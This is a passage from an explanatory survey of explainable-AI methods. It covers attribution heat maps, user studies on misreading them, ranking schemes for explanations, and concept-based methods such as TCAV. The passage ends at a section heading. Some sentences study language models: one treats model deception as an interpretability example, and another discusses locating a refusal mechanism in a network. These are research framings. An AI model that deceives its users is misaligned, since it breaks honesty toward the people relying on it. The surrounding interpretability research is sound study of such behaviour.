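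Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use.

Both teams also checked whether people did better with maps that covered the labelled object. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship. These results are another reason not to use automatic scores in place of tests with people, but they are little evidence about fidelity, because a map that covers the object may look plausible without being faithful to the model.

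Attributions have had more success outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attributions helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews and predict which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. But they also cite evidence that explanations of text can improve people's accuracy by making them agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, the person can gain 10 percentage points by always agreeing, without understanding the model.

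### Finding hidden faults

The best-known success of attribution is the "Clever Hans" study, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to people's body language. The study found that an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses was also relying on an unintended cue. Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when they added the tag.

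The classifier was an older type, not a deep network, but engineers can look for the same fault in deep networks. The researchers also grouped similar heat maps automatically, so a person could inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps.

The heat maps suggested a fault, and editing the pictures confirmed it. The editing was essential because heat maps can highlight a watermark that a network did not learn to rely on. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on images with watermarks that predicted the label, images with watermarks that did not, and images without watermarks. All the attribution methods gave watermarks high importance in all three cases. The paper concludes that visually striking features, such as those with high contrast, get high scores whatever the network has learned. However, an unfamiliar watermark may actually affect a network's output,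 in which case a high score would be accurate. Removing the watermark and running the network again would show whether it does.

The photographer's tag was also easy to recognise as a fault once somebody saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered users who did not know what fault to look for. They planted artefacts in the data, trained models to rely on them, and tested whether attributions and two other kinds of explanation could reveal this reliance. All three were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

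*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may still be effective. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect an unknown artefact. But explanations can contain information that a person would not notice about a fault, and an engineer usually has one suspect model and no clean version to compare it with.

### How people misread scores

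Training in data science does not prevent people from misreading attributions. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP plots and another interpretability tool, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether they would have worked better without the tools. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as evidence that practitioners overlook fidelity and sometimes choose an explanation method because it is popular.

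People sometimes misread attributions because the display leaves out the direction of each feature's effect. Before their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's output. Everyone who saw signed attributions worked out that they should weigh the bars for one label against the bars for the other. People who saw only positive importance scores used several strategies. One student chose the label by checking whether "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, and ignored how much of either the wine contained. Another gave up on the scores after they led to wrong answers.

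In the main experiment, 22% to 35% of the test sessions with importance scores best matched a strategy that ignored the scores. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred each person's strategy from only 18 answers. They suggest that saliency maps that omit negative values may be harder to interpret for the same reason.

People also have to guess what a network detects in a highlighted region. Their expectations can mislead them, as with the clinician and the fatty liver, but they also guess wrongly when they have no expectations. In the experiment with curves, where no prior knowledge could help, 31 of the 51 people who saw correctly placed heat maps named the wrong pattern, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlighted area.

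Readers may also mistake a feature's contribution to a model's prediction for a cause of the outcome in the world. The experiments above tested only what people believed about models, so they do not show how often this happens.

Even the strength of the highlighting can be hard to judge. Hendrik Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed people text in which the colour of each word indicated its importance to a model, and asked them to rate that importance. The ratings depended partly on irrelevant details such as word length. Showing the scores as bar charts instead reduced some of these errors. In a later study, Alon Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that the highlighting of neighbouring words also affected the ratings, and that the effect depended on whether the words formed a phrase. Such errors can mislead someone even when every score is correct.

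It is uncertain how far such results apply to today's language models, because a classifier returns one label, while a chatbot's answer contains many words, each of which can have its own set of scores. The 2026 experiments with tables and curves do not address this difference.

People often misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In the experiment with curves, 59% of participants with correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group did little better than guessing. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. In the HIVE studies, participants rated their own understanding lower after they saw their scores.

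Researchers still use such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed 60 pairs of images and maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings can show which maps people prefer, but not whether people could predict the network's output or notice its mistakes.

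### Faults of the system and faults of reading

Bove and colleagues divide failed explanations into those that call for repairing the system and those that call for changing how people use it. When an explanation fails, the developer needs to know which kind it is.

| Category | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading | The prediction is wrong, or the explanation is unfaithful |
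| System | Contradictory | Two methods disagree, or similar cases get different scores |
| User | Mismatched | The explanation answers a different question from the user's |
| User | Counterintuitive | An expert rejects a faithful explanation that conflicts with what they know |
| User | Biased inference | A person trusts a prediction more because it comes with an explanation |

Some failures come from the system, like the shifted heat maps in the experiment with curves, and others come from the reader, like misjudging a highlighted word because of its length. Some involve both, as when participants in the HIVE studies failed to notice that the network's prediction was wrong and accepted it.

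The maps of foxes do not fit easily into either category. They may have been faithful, and people may have read them carefully, but the maps did not show what the network had detected. "Mismatched" is probably the closest description, though it is odd to call this a fault of the user. Bove and colleagues report a similar case from a workshop on a diagnostic tool, where many doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the feature importances the tool provided. Training the doctors to read importances would not have given them those hypotheses.

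The typology is also too generous in treating gradient-based methods as faithful by design because they calculate a fixed formula. Guided Backprop calculates its formula correctly, but its maps often barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. A developer who assumed such a method was faithful might blame users for a fault in the explanations.

Bove and colleagues sensibly recommend checking an explanation's fidelity before testing it with users, since developers can check fidelity on their own. A later user test can show whether the explanations help if one group sees no explanations and another sees maps made without the model. Such a test need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, and the Grad-CAM version of the four-way test in HIVE cost $70.

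## What levels of explanation have been proposed?

Critics who find feature attribution too shallow often rank explanations in levels and put attribution near the bottom. Some rankings are based on how meaningful an explanation is to its readers, and others on what the explaining system can do, which causal question the explanation answers, or how abstractly it describes a network. Attribution's position depends on the criterion, and in one of the best-known schemes it belongs at the most abstract level.

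### Semantic richness

Dimanov's thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, formulates five levels of semantic richness for evaluating explanations. Its abstract does not list them, but it indicates that explanations built from units people recognise rank above importance scores for pixels or characters.

To produce richer explanations, Dimanov developed two methods, DGINN and CME, which break down the function a network computes. Dimanov reports that they can extract representations of particular classes from 5% of a network's parameters, and representations of concepts with an average F1 score of 86%. An F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For example, a method that is right 90% of the time when it reports a wheel (precision) and finds 82% of the wheels (recall) has an F1 score of 86% for wheels. The score measures how accurately a method recovers concepts, but not how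 meaningful an explanation is to people, so it can't be used to rank explanations by richness.

### Visible workings and readable symbols

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) classifies whole systems. An opaque system gives users no insight into how it produces its output. An interpretable system lets users study and understand the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs, for example by comparing the weights in a regression. A comprehensible system supplies symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output, and users relate these symbols to the input using their own knowledge.

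Doran and colleagues doubt that most users can interpret a deep network in this sense. Adding a heat map does not change that, but a heat map counts as a symbol, so it makes an opaque network comprehensible. The network's inner workings can still be opaque, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a network a "communicating black box".

Users have to work out what the symbols mean, and people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. Doran and colleagues therefore want "truly explainable" systems that do this reasoning automatically. A classifier might report "stripes", "hooves" and "mane" in a photograph, and a reasoning program could combine these with stored knowledge about animals to explain why the photograph shows a zebra. This would spare users some guesswork, but it would show only that the label follows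 from the symbols, and the network might have reached the label in another way.

### What the explaining system can do

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) also propose a five-level scale, unrelated to Dimanov's, in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. Their scale ranks systems by their abilities and is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

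- Level 0: the system gives no explanation.
- Level 1: it gives one type of explanation, such as a heat map.
- Level 2: it adds another type, such as a sentence about the animal in the picture.
- Level 3: it adjusts the explanation to what the user knows, so that a patient gets a simpler account than a therapist.
- Level 4: it discusses the explanation with the user.

Atakishiyev and colleagues put LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM at Level 1, and in 2020 they knew of no method at Level 3 or 4. Language models have since made conversation much easier to add. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), for example, starts with an algorithmic level concerned with fidelity and builds up to natural-language explanations.

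Each level after Level 0 adds one component to the level below, so the scale has places for only five of the 16 possible combinations of the four components. For example, it has no place for a chatbot that answers questions about a heat map but offers no other type of explanation and has no information about the user. Such a chatbot has the component that defines Level 4 but lacks those that define Levels 2 and 3. Atakishiyev and colleagues expect some measure to confirm that higher levels are better, but they also warn readers not to infer that a system is better because it includes dialogue.

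Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, rank explanations by how much of a decision's background they cover, from the system's immediate reaction to its social and cultural setting. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. A narrow explanation is that the car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. A broader one might be that the car was trying to stay in the right-hand lane for an exit, or that it believed the person was giving way. A still broader one is that the car expected the person to let it continue because it had the right of way.

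Attribution belongs at the narrow end of the scale, because it identifies the parts of an input that affected one decision. The higher levels don't apply to an image classifier because, as Dazeley and colleagues point out, such a network has no motivations or desires to justify. Their scale is therefore a reason to want more than attribution for a car that has goals, but it doesn't show that a heat map is inadequate for an image classifier.

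Even for a car, a broader explanation can leave out an important fact, as an accident involving an Uber car shows. According to preliminary findings that Dazeley and colleagues cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but the emergency braking function was not enabled. An explanation of the car's beliefs about the pedestrian would not have included that setting.

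### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl's ladder of causation orders questions rather than systems, on three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) links these to observing the world, changing it, and imagining that it had been different.

| Rung | Notation | Question about aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Association | p(y given x) | Do people who take aspirin have headaches more often? |
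| Intervention | p(y given do(x)) | Will taking aspirin cure my headache? |
| Counterfactual | p(y_x′ given x, y) | Would my headache have gone without the aspirin I took? |

The notation do(x) means that somebody sets x, and y_x′ is the outcome that would have occurred if x had been x′ instead. The first two questions can have opposite answers. If people mostly take aspirin when their heads hurt, aspirin use and headaches are positively correlated in the data even though aspirin relieves headaches.

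*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the rungs are ordered because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions on the two lower rungs, while information from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one.

Researchers disagree about where attribution belongs on the ladder. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) put the question "which features are most important?" on the association rung. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) instead lists pixel attributions among methods on the intervention rung.

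Both can be right, because a method's rung depends on how it treats absent features. Even for the same prediction, conditional SHAP scores concern association, while marginal SHAP scores concern intervention.

Karim and colleagues also suggest climbing the ladder in stages. An analyst would first select the features that correlate strongly with the output, then look for causes among them, and finally ask counterfactual questions about those causes. The first stage can discard a cause. The signal from the microphone that records only a machine's hum is uncorrelated with the output of the model that recovers the voice, but changing that signal changes the output. The ladder ranks questions, so the features found on a higher rung need not be a subset of those found on a lower one.

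An analyst can often reach the top rung for an input feature by rerunning a deterministic network on the same case with one value changed. This is harder for concepts. To find out whether a network would still have output "zebra" if the animal had lacked stripes, the analyst needs a copy of the photograph that differs only in the stripes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to explanations of a network's inner parts, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in one layer predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activity makes refusals more common, the researcher may conclude that the change has that effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher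 has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist with new kinds of request.

Joshi and colleagues place popular mechanistic methods on lower rungs than many of their users do. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features, which researchers then try to name. The features and their automatically written descriptions are evidence about association. Circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, reaches the intervention rung when researchers switch those parts off. Claims that a feature *is* a certain concept, or that a circuit is the key cause of a behaviour, belong on the counterfactual rung.

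*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes a related ordering based on what an explanation describes: a fitted model, the observed sample, the wider population, or the causal mechanism in the world. It requires stronger evidence at each level. SHAP and LIME begin at the lowest level because their scores describe one fitted model. A claim can be true of the causal mechanism but not of the model, although the paper calls the levels nested. For example, smoking can cause a disease even if a hospital's model of that disease does not use smoking status.

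### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, described three levels of analysis for any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, which concerns a system's goal, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in a form such as decimal or binary and follows rules such as adding the last digits first and carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or circuits that carry out the rules. The register performs the same addition, such as 89 + 12 = 101, whether it uses decimal or binary, and whether it is built from gears or silicon.

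The philosopher Carlos Zednik has also applied these levels to explainable AI. With colleagues, he uses deception in language models as an example. At the computational level, a researcher would ask what counts as lying and when a model does it. At the algorithmic level, the researcher would ask how the model represents the truth and combines that representation with an intention to deceive. At the implementation level, the researcher would ask which layers and units do this. Zednik and his colleagues think that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

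The computational level also includes the question of which aspects of an input determine whether a model lies. Attribution can be used to answer such questions because it relates a network's output to its input. Methods that satisfy implementation invariance cannot explain a network at a lower level. Attribution therefore belongs to the computational level, the most abstract of Marr's levels, but it covers only a small part of it, since it does not show what task a network performs or why that task is worth performing.

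He et al. argue that each of Marr's levels contributes something the others do not. The levels therefore do not rank explanations by quality. They repeat Marr's advice that anyone interested in how birds fly should start with aerodynamics instead of the materials in feathers. Someone repairing a damaged feather would need to start elsewhere.

### Two ways to explain "zebra"

A single prediction can illustrate the difference between Pearl's ladder and Marr's levels. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". One of its hidden units returns s, which is 1 if the picture contains stripes and 0 otherwise. Another returns h, which is 1 if the picture contains a horse shape and 0 otherwise. The output for "zebra" is max(0, s + h − 1), which is 1 only if both are present.

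| Scheme | Level | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Association | The network labels most photographs of striped animals "zebra", and no others. |
| Pearl | Intervention | Recolouring striped coats plain brown in a set of zebra photographs stops the network from labelling them "zebra". |
| Pearl | Counterfactual | If the animal in this photograph had had a plain brown coat, the network would not have labelled it "zebra". |
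| Marr | Goal | The network gives photographs the labels that people would give them, because its developers trained it to match people's labels. |
| Marr | Algorithm | The network looks for stripes and for the shape of a horse, and returns "zebra" if it finds both. |
| Marr | Implementation | The output unit receives s and h with weights of 1, subtracts 1 from their sum, and returns the result if it is positive. |

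Pearl's three explanations make increasingly demanding claims about the effect of stripes. Marr's describe different aspects of the network, and none of them replaces another. Evidence for a claim at one of Marr's levels can come from different rungs of Pearl's ladder. For example, the claim that a unit detects stripes is about implementation. A researcher could base it on a correlation between the unit's activity and stripes, or on finding that altering stripes in photographs alters that activity.

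Marr's algorithmic explanation does not determine the implementation. A second network could calculate s − max(0, s − h), which gives the same results whenever s and h are 0 or 1. It contains an inner unit, max(0, s − h), that the first network lacks. This unit is active only for stripes without the shape of a horse, as in a photograph of a tiger. If it failed, the second network would label the tiger "zebra". An engineer would therefore need to know which network she had to predict the effects of damage, but not to explain why the animal was labelled a zebra.

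### Do the rankings agree?

The schemes put attribution in different places because they do not rank the same thing.

| Ordering | Criterion | Where attribution falls |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Deep Learning* | How meaningful the units are | Below concept-based explanations |
| Doran and colleagues | Whether users can follow the mathematics or reason from symbols | Makes a network comprehensible, but not interpretable |
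| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Abilities of the explaining system | Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Dazeley and colleagues | How much of the background to a decision the explanation covers | The narrow end |
| Pearl's ladder | Causal question | Association or intervention, depending on the method |
| *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* | What the claim is about | The fitted model, the lowest of four |
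| Marr's levels | Abstraction | Goal, the most abstract |

Some of these rankings put the same two explanations in opposite orders. An automatically written label for a sparse autoencoder feature, such as "stripes", ranks above a pixel's marginal SHAP score for semantic richness, because people know what stripes are. The label ranks below the score on Pearl's ladder, because it rests on a correlation, while the score measures what happens when a program changes the pixel.

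Doran and colleagues treat interpretable and comprehensible systems as separate improvements on opaque ones and rank neither above the other, so their classification is only a partial ranking. They give the example of a doctor explaining a diagnosis, where the better explanation depends on the audience. A patient wants to hear about a few high-level findings, while another doctor wants to check how the symptoms and test results lead to the diagnosis.

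Explanations are hard to rank by both richness and fidelity when one is richer and another is more faithful. Suppose one explanation scores 3 for richness and 60% for fidelity, and another scores 1 and 90%. A weighted sum of the two scores gives a ranking, but the order depends on the weights. With richness + 10 × fidelity, the totals are 9 and 10, so the second explanation ranks higher. With richness + 5 × fidelity, they are 6 and 5.5, so the first does.

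Pearl's ladder comes closest to a total order, but it does not rank every property that matters in an explanation. Counterfactual claims are on its top rung, yet a claim such as "If pixel 4,071 had been darker, the network would have answered 'horse'" may be true and still mean almost nothing to a person.

### Disputed terms

The categories of explanation are not settled. Doran and colleagues counted words related to explanation in papers presented from 2007 to 2016 at conferences on machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science, and found that authors used these words to mean different things. Some wanted to probe how a system worked, and others wanted to relate an output to a particular example.

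Later reviewers have redrawn or dropped the distinction that Doran and colleagues proposed. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, makes interaction with the user part of comprehensible AI. A classifier that prints a fixed heat map is therefore comprehensible by Doran and colleagues' definition but not by this one. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) mentions another researcher who uses "comprehensibility" as a synonym for interpretability.

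The health-care survey argues that the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems is unnecessary in practice, because hidden inner workings limit how accurately anyone can describe a model, and a measure of fidelity already takes them into account. This is true if fidelity covers the inner workings. But people often measure fidelity by comparing outputs, and by that measure the same explanation would be perfectly faithful to both of the zebra networks above. The distinction therefore still matters to users who need to tell such networks apart.

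"Semantic" is even more confusing, because it is used in two different senses. Dimanov uses it to mean meaningful to people, which puts pixel scores at a disadvantage. Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise write that a saliency map does not account for what an image means. But *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) classifies both LIME and Grad-CAM as semantic, because it uses the word as logicians do. In logic, a formula such as "stripes and horse shape imply zebra" is syntax, and semantics connects its symbols to concrete things, such as a patch of a photograph. The paper says existing taxonomies often neglect this distinction. The apparent disagreement about heat maps among these three works is mostly a difference in how they use "semantic".

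Researchers who study mechanisms instead of attributions also face this problem. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. They ask researchers to state which quantity they want to know, which changes to the network would reveal it, and which other hypotheses would fit the same evidence. This takes more work than assigning an explanation to a level, but it keeps two people from using the same label for different claims.

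### Richness without fidelity

An explanation can easily become richer but less faithful to the model. Suppose a developer attaches a captioning program to an image classifier, and the program writes, "This is a zebra because it has black and white stripes and a short, upright mane." If the program receives only the photograph and the label, it would write the same sentence whether the classifier had relied on the stripes or on the grass behind them. The caption would also fail the randomisation test if the label were held fixed, even though readers might find it very convincing.

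Adding this caption to a heat map would move the system from Level 1 to Level 2 on Atakishiyev and colleagues' scale. They even allow that an explanation may not have to be factual, as long as the recipient finds it satisfactory. Satisfaction would be a bad standard for choosing explanations, though it may fairly describe how people judge them. Dazeley and colleagues are more careful. They recognise that a system could mislead people with its explanations, and want others to be able to verify how it generates them.

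Simplification can reduce fidelity in a less harmful way. If stripes contribute 0.6 to a score of 1, the shape of a horse 0.3 and grass 0.1, the explanation "It has stripes" is true but leaves out 40% of the score. Doran and colleagues consider incomplete explanations desirable in some cases, such as when a doctor spares a patient worrying details that don't affect the treatment. Whether the omission is acceptable depends on what the reader will use the explanation for. Leaving out the grass would be a serious fault if the reader were checking whether the network relies on backgrounds.

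An explanation can be both rich and faithful, though. For the network that computes max(0, s + h − 1), "it found stripes and the shape of a horse" is richer than a list of pixel scores and also exactly right, because two of the network's units correspond to things people can name. If its units responded to patterns without names, a sentence about stripes would be at best an approximation.

### Does an explanation have to look inside?

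The disagreement about levels is partly about how deep an explanation must go. On the mechanistic view, explaining a network's behaviour means identifying its relevant parts, finding out what each one does and showing how they produce the behaviour together. The philosopher John Zerilli disagrees, arguing that an explanation need not expose a system's inner workings.

Everyday explanations of people's decisions support Zerilli's position. A patient can accept a diagnosis, or ask for a second opinion, without knowing what happened in the doctor's brain. Inner detail is also not always enough. Zerilli and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections in a small worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Many readers of an explanation also need a cause that lies outside the network. For example, a refused applicant who wants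 to correct an error needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, not which hidden units responded to them.

The analogy with people is imperfect, because the doctor can usually give reasons that have some connection with how she reached the diagnosis, while a captioning program may have no connection with the classifier it describes. An explanation that leaves out the network's inner workings must still describe its behaviour accurately, and someone has to test whether it does.

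The case for looking inside a network is strongest when behavioural tests are likely to miss something, such as a fault that only very rare inputs trigger. An engineer who could identify the part responsible might find the fault without seeing such an input. This argument assumes that she can recognise the part and that her account of it holds beyond the cases she has tested. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that explained a behaviour on one set of inputs but proved brittle on others.

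Some interpretability researchers now take what they call a pragmatic approach, judging their work by measurable results on a chosen task instead of pursuing an understanding of a network's internals as an end in itself. Joshi and colleagues consider this compatible with their own position, but point out that success on one task does not show when the result will carry over to another. An engineer could still use a method without understanding the network if she knew the conditions under which it had worked.

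*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) argues that the growing complexity of deep-learning models challenges purely decompositional strategies, which explain a system by taking it apart. Topological explanation, the alternative in the paper's title, explains a system by the pattern of its connections, without describing every part. A classic example explains why nobody could cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk, whatever the bridges were made of. All four areas of land had an odd number of bridges, and such a walk is possible only if at most two do.

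A similar argument can apply to a network. If each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a 3 by 3 square of positions in the layer below, a unit in the fourth layer depends on at most 9 by 9 pixels. No unit in the first four layers can respond to a combination of two stripes more than eight pixels apart, whatever its weights. This explanation describes part of the network's inner structure without stating what any unit detects. It would be hard to place on a scale of semantic richness because it doesn't mention the meaning of anything in the picture, but it can rule out any explanation of the output "zebra" that relies on one of these units detecting such a combination.

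## Do concept-based and mechanistic explanations overcome these limits?

Concept-based explanations can describe what a network detected, and mechanistic explanations can describe how its parts combined what they detected. This makes both richer than feature attributions, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. Both usually involve importance scores, which have many of the same problems as pixel scores. Both also depend on names for directions or units inside the network, and a name can be wrong even when its score is right.

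### Testing a network for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images.

1. The user collects images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The program runs the network on both sets and records the activity of the units in one layer.
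2. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activity apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
3. For each image x of a class, it calculates how fast the class score h would change if the layer's activity a moved slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

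Suppose a layer has two units, one for stripes and one for grass. Striped images produce activity of (2, 0) or (2, 1), and random images produce (0, 0) or (0, 1). The boundary runs halfway between the two sets, so the CAV for stripes is (1, 0). If the zebra score is 3a₁ + a₂, then S(x) = 3 for every zebra photograph and the TCAV score for stripes is 1. The CAV for grass is (0, 1), so S(x) = 1 and the TCAV score is also 1. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), so it does not show that stripes count three times as much as grass.

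Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a spurious result that made dots seem important for recognizing zebras.

TCAV can show that a concept matters to a classifier when a heat map cannot. Using it on two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons. A heat map could highlight the person wearing the apron without showing that gender mattered.

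They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were correct, then removed the captions to see how much each network relied on them. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, while for cucumbers the balance varied. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

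However, the comparison gave TCAV an advantage. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have read them correctly. The researchers also defined the two candidate concepts in advance, whereas an engineer who did not suspect the captions would have had no reason to test for them.

### Attribution over concepts

TCAV relies on a gradient, so it can fail through saturation just as a saliency map can. If every zebra photograph has more than enough stripes and mane for the maximum zebra score, both concepts get a TCAV score of 0, even if the network uses only those two concepts.

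In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) divide concept methods in general into two steps, extracting concepts and estimating their importance. They show that the second step is feature attribution with concepts in place of pixels.

Extraction starts from a layer's activity a for many images of a class and looks for a small set of directions, v₁ to vₖ, that can approximately rebuild it:

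a ≈ u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ

Here uᵢ is the amount of concept i in an image. Methods differ in what amounts they allow. K-means clustering assigns each image to a single concept, so it cannot describe a zebra in grass as a mixture of the two. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts, such as "minus two units of grass", which are hard to interpret. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several concepts at once but no negative amounts, and Fel and colleagues favour it as a compromise.

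The second step is to measure how the output depends on u₁ to uₖ. TCAV uses the gradient with respect to each amount, and Fel and colleagues derive seven other measures from attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. These measures bring back the problem of choosing a baseline. Their deletion test removes a concept by setting its amount to 0, but the result may differ from the activity the network would produce for a real photograph without the concept. Joint effects are also a problem again, since the scores may not show whether the network needs both stripes and mane or only one of them.

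Fel and colleagues do prove one result that pixel attributions lack. In the layer just before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the units' activity, so the score of the rebuilt activity is

h = u₁(v₁ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + b

where w holds the weights of the output. Each concept then has an exact contribution. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and two other methods give the best possible results on three tests of fidelity, including deletion and insertion. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is no obstacle here, since it does not apply to linear functions.

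This guarantee covers only the network's last step. The nonlinear computation and feature interactions happen in earlier layers, before the concepts appear. If the last layer contains a concept that people name "striped horse", its exact contribution to the zebra score does not show how the network computed that concept.

The guarantee also covers only the reconstructed activity, which doesn't capture all of the original. With NMF, the relative reconstruction error ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 (0 is perfect) across three image classifiers. A concept missing from the list cannot receive a score, however important it is to the output.

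Concept-based explanations can still be informative. Among photographs of lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of cases. Where "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network also labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. But the researchers named these concepts by looking at images, so the names may not match what the network detects, which is the same problem of semantic match that heat maps have. For example, a concept called "peel texture" might respond to any fine, glossy dimples.

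### How the examples shape a concept

A CAV depends on everything that distinguishes the example images from the random ones, including properties the user did not intend. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to red, and all the user's striped examples are red. The examples produce activity of (1, 1) and the random images (0, 0), so the CAV points equally towards both properties, at about (0.71, 0.71). If the score for "fire engine" depends only on the red unit, S(x) is 0.71 for every image, and "stripes" gets a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the training with other random images would not reveal the mistake, because the CAV would point in the same direction each time.

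Nicolson, Schut and colleagues call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability* (2024). It can come from the user's examples or from a network that represents two related concepts in similar directions. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. In the red and striped example, the CAV for "stripes" would be suspiciously similar to one for "red".

A CAV also depends on the random images used for comparison. If a user wants a CAV for a pattern in skin lesions and compares lesions that have the pattern with holiday photographs, the classifier can separate the two sets by detecting skin instead of the pattern. Lesions without the pattern would make a better comparison. Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a network that classifies melanoma and found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change what a CAV meant, and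 that entanglement made some results impossible to interpret.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues generated images with stripes on either the left or the right, and found that the two sets produced different CAVs. This misleads a user who thinks she has tested for stripes in general, but a user who knows this can compare scores for the two CAVs to check whether the network treats a striped object the same way wherever it is.

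CAVs from different layers need not agree either. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, a − 1) from a unit's activity a, and the concept adds 1 to a. The next layer's value then rises from 1 to 2 if a starts at 2, but stays at 0 if a starts at 0. No single vector in the next layer has both effects, so a concept does not keep one direction through the network. Nicolson and colleagues therefore suggest making CAVs for several layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticises an earlier attempt to link CAVs across layers because its connections do not align with the network's own structure and make it hard to find where a concept emerges.

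Automatic extraction saves the user from collecting examples, but it introduces other choices. One early method, ACE, cuts photographs into segments and clusters them. The network needs complete images of a fixed size, so ACE fills in and rescales the segments. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) argues that this distorts the network's predictions, much as blanked pixels do in a deletion test.

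### Concepts that a network detects but does not use

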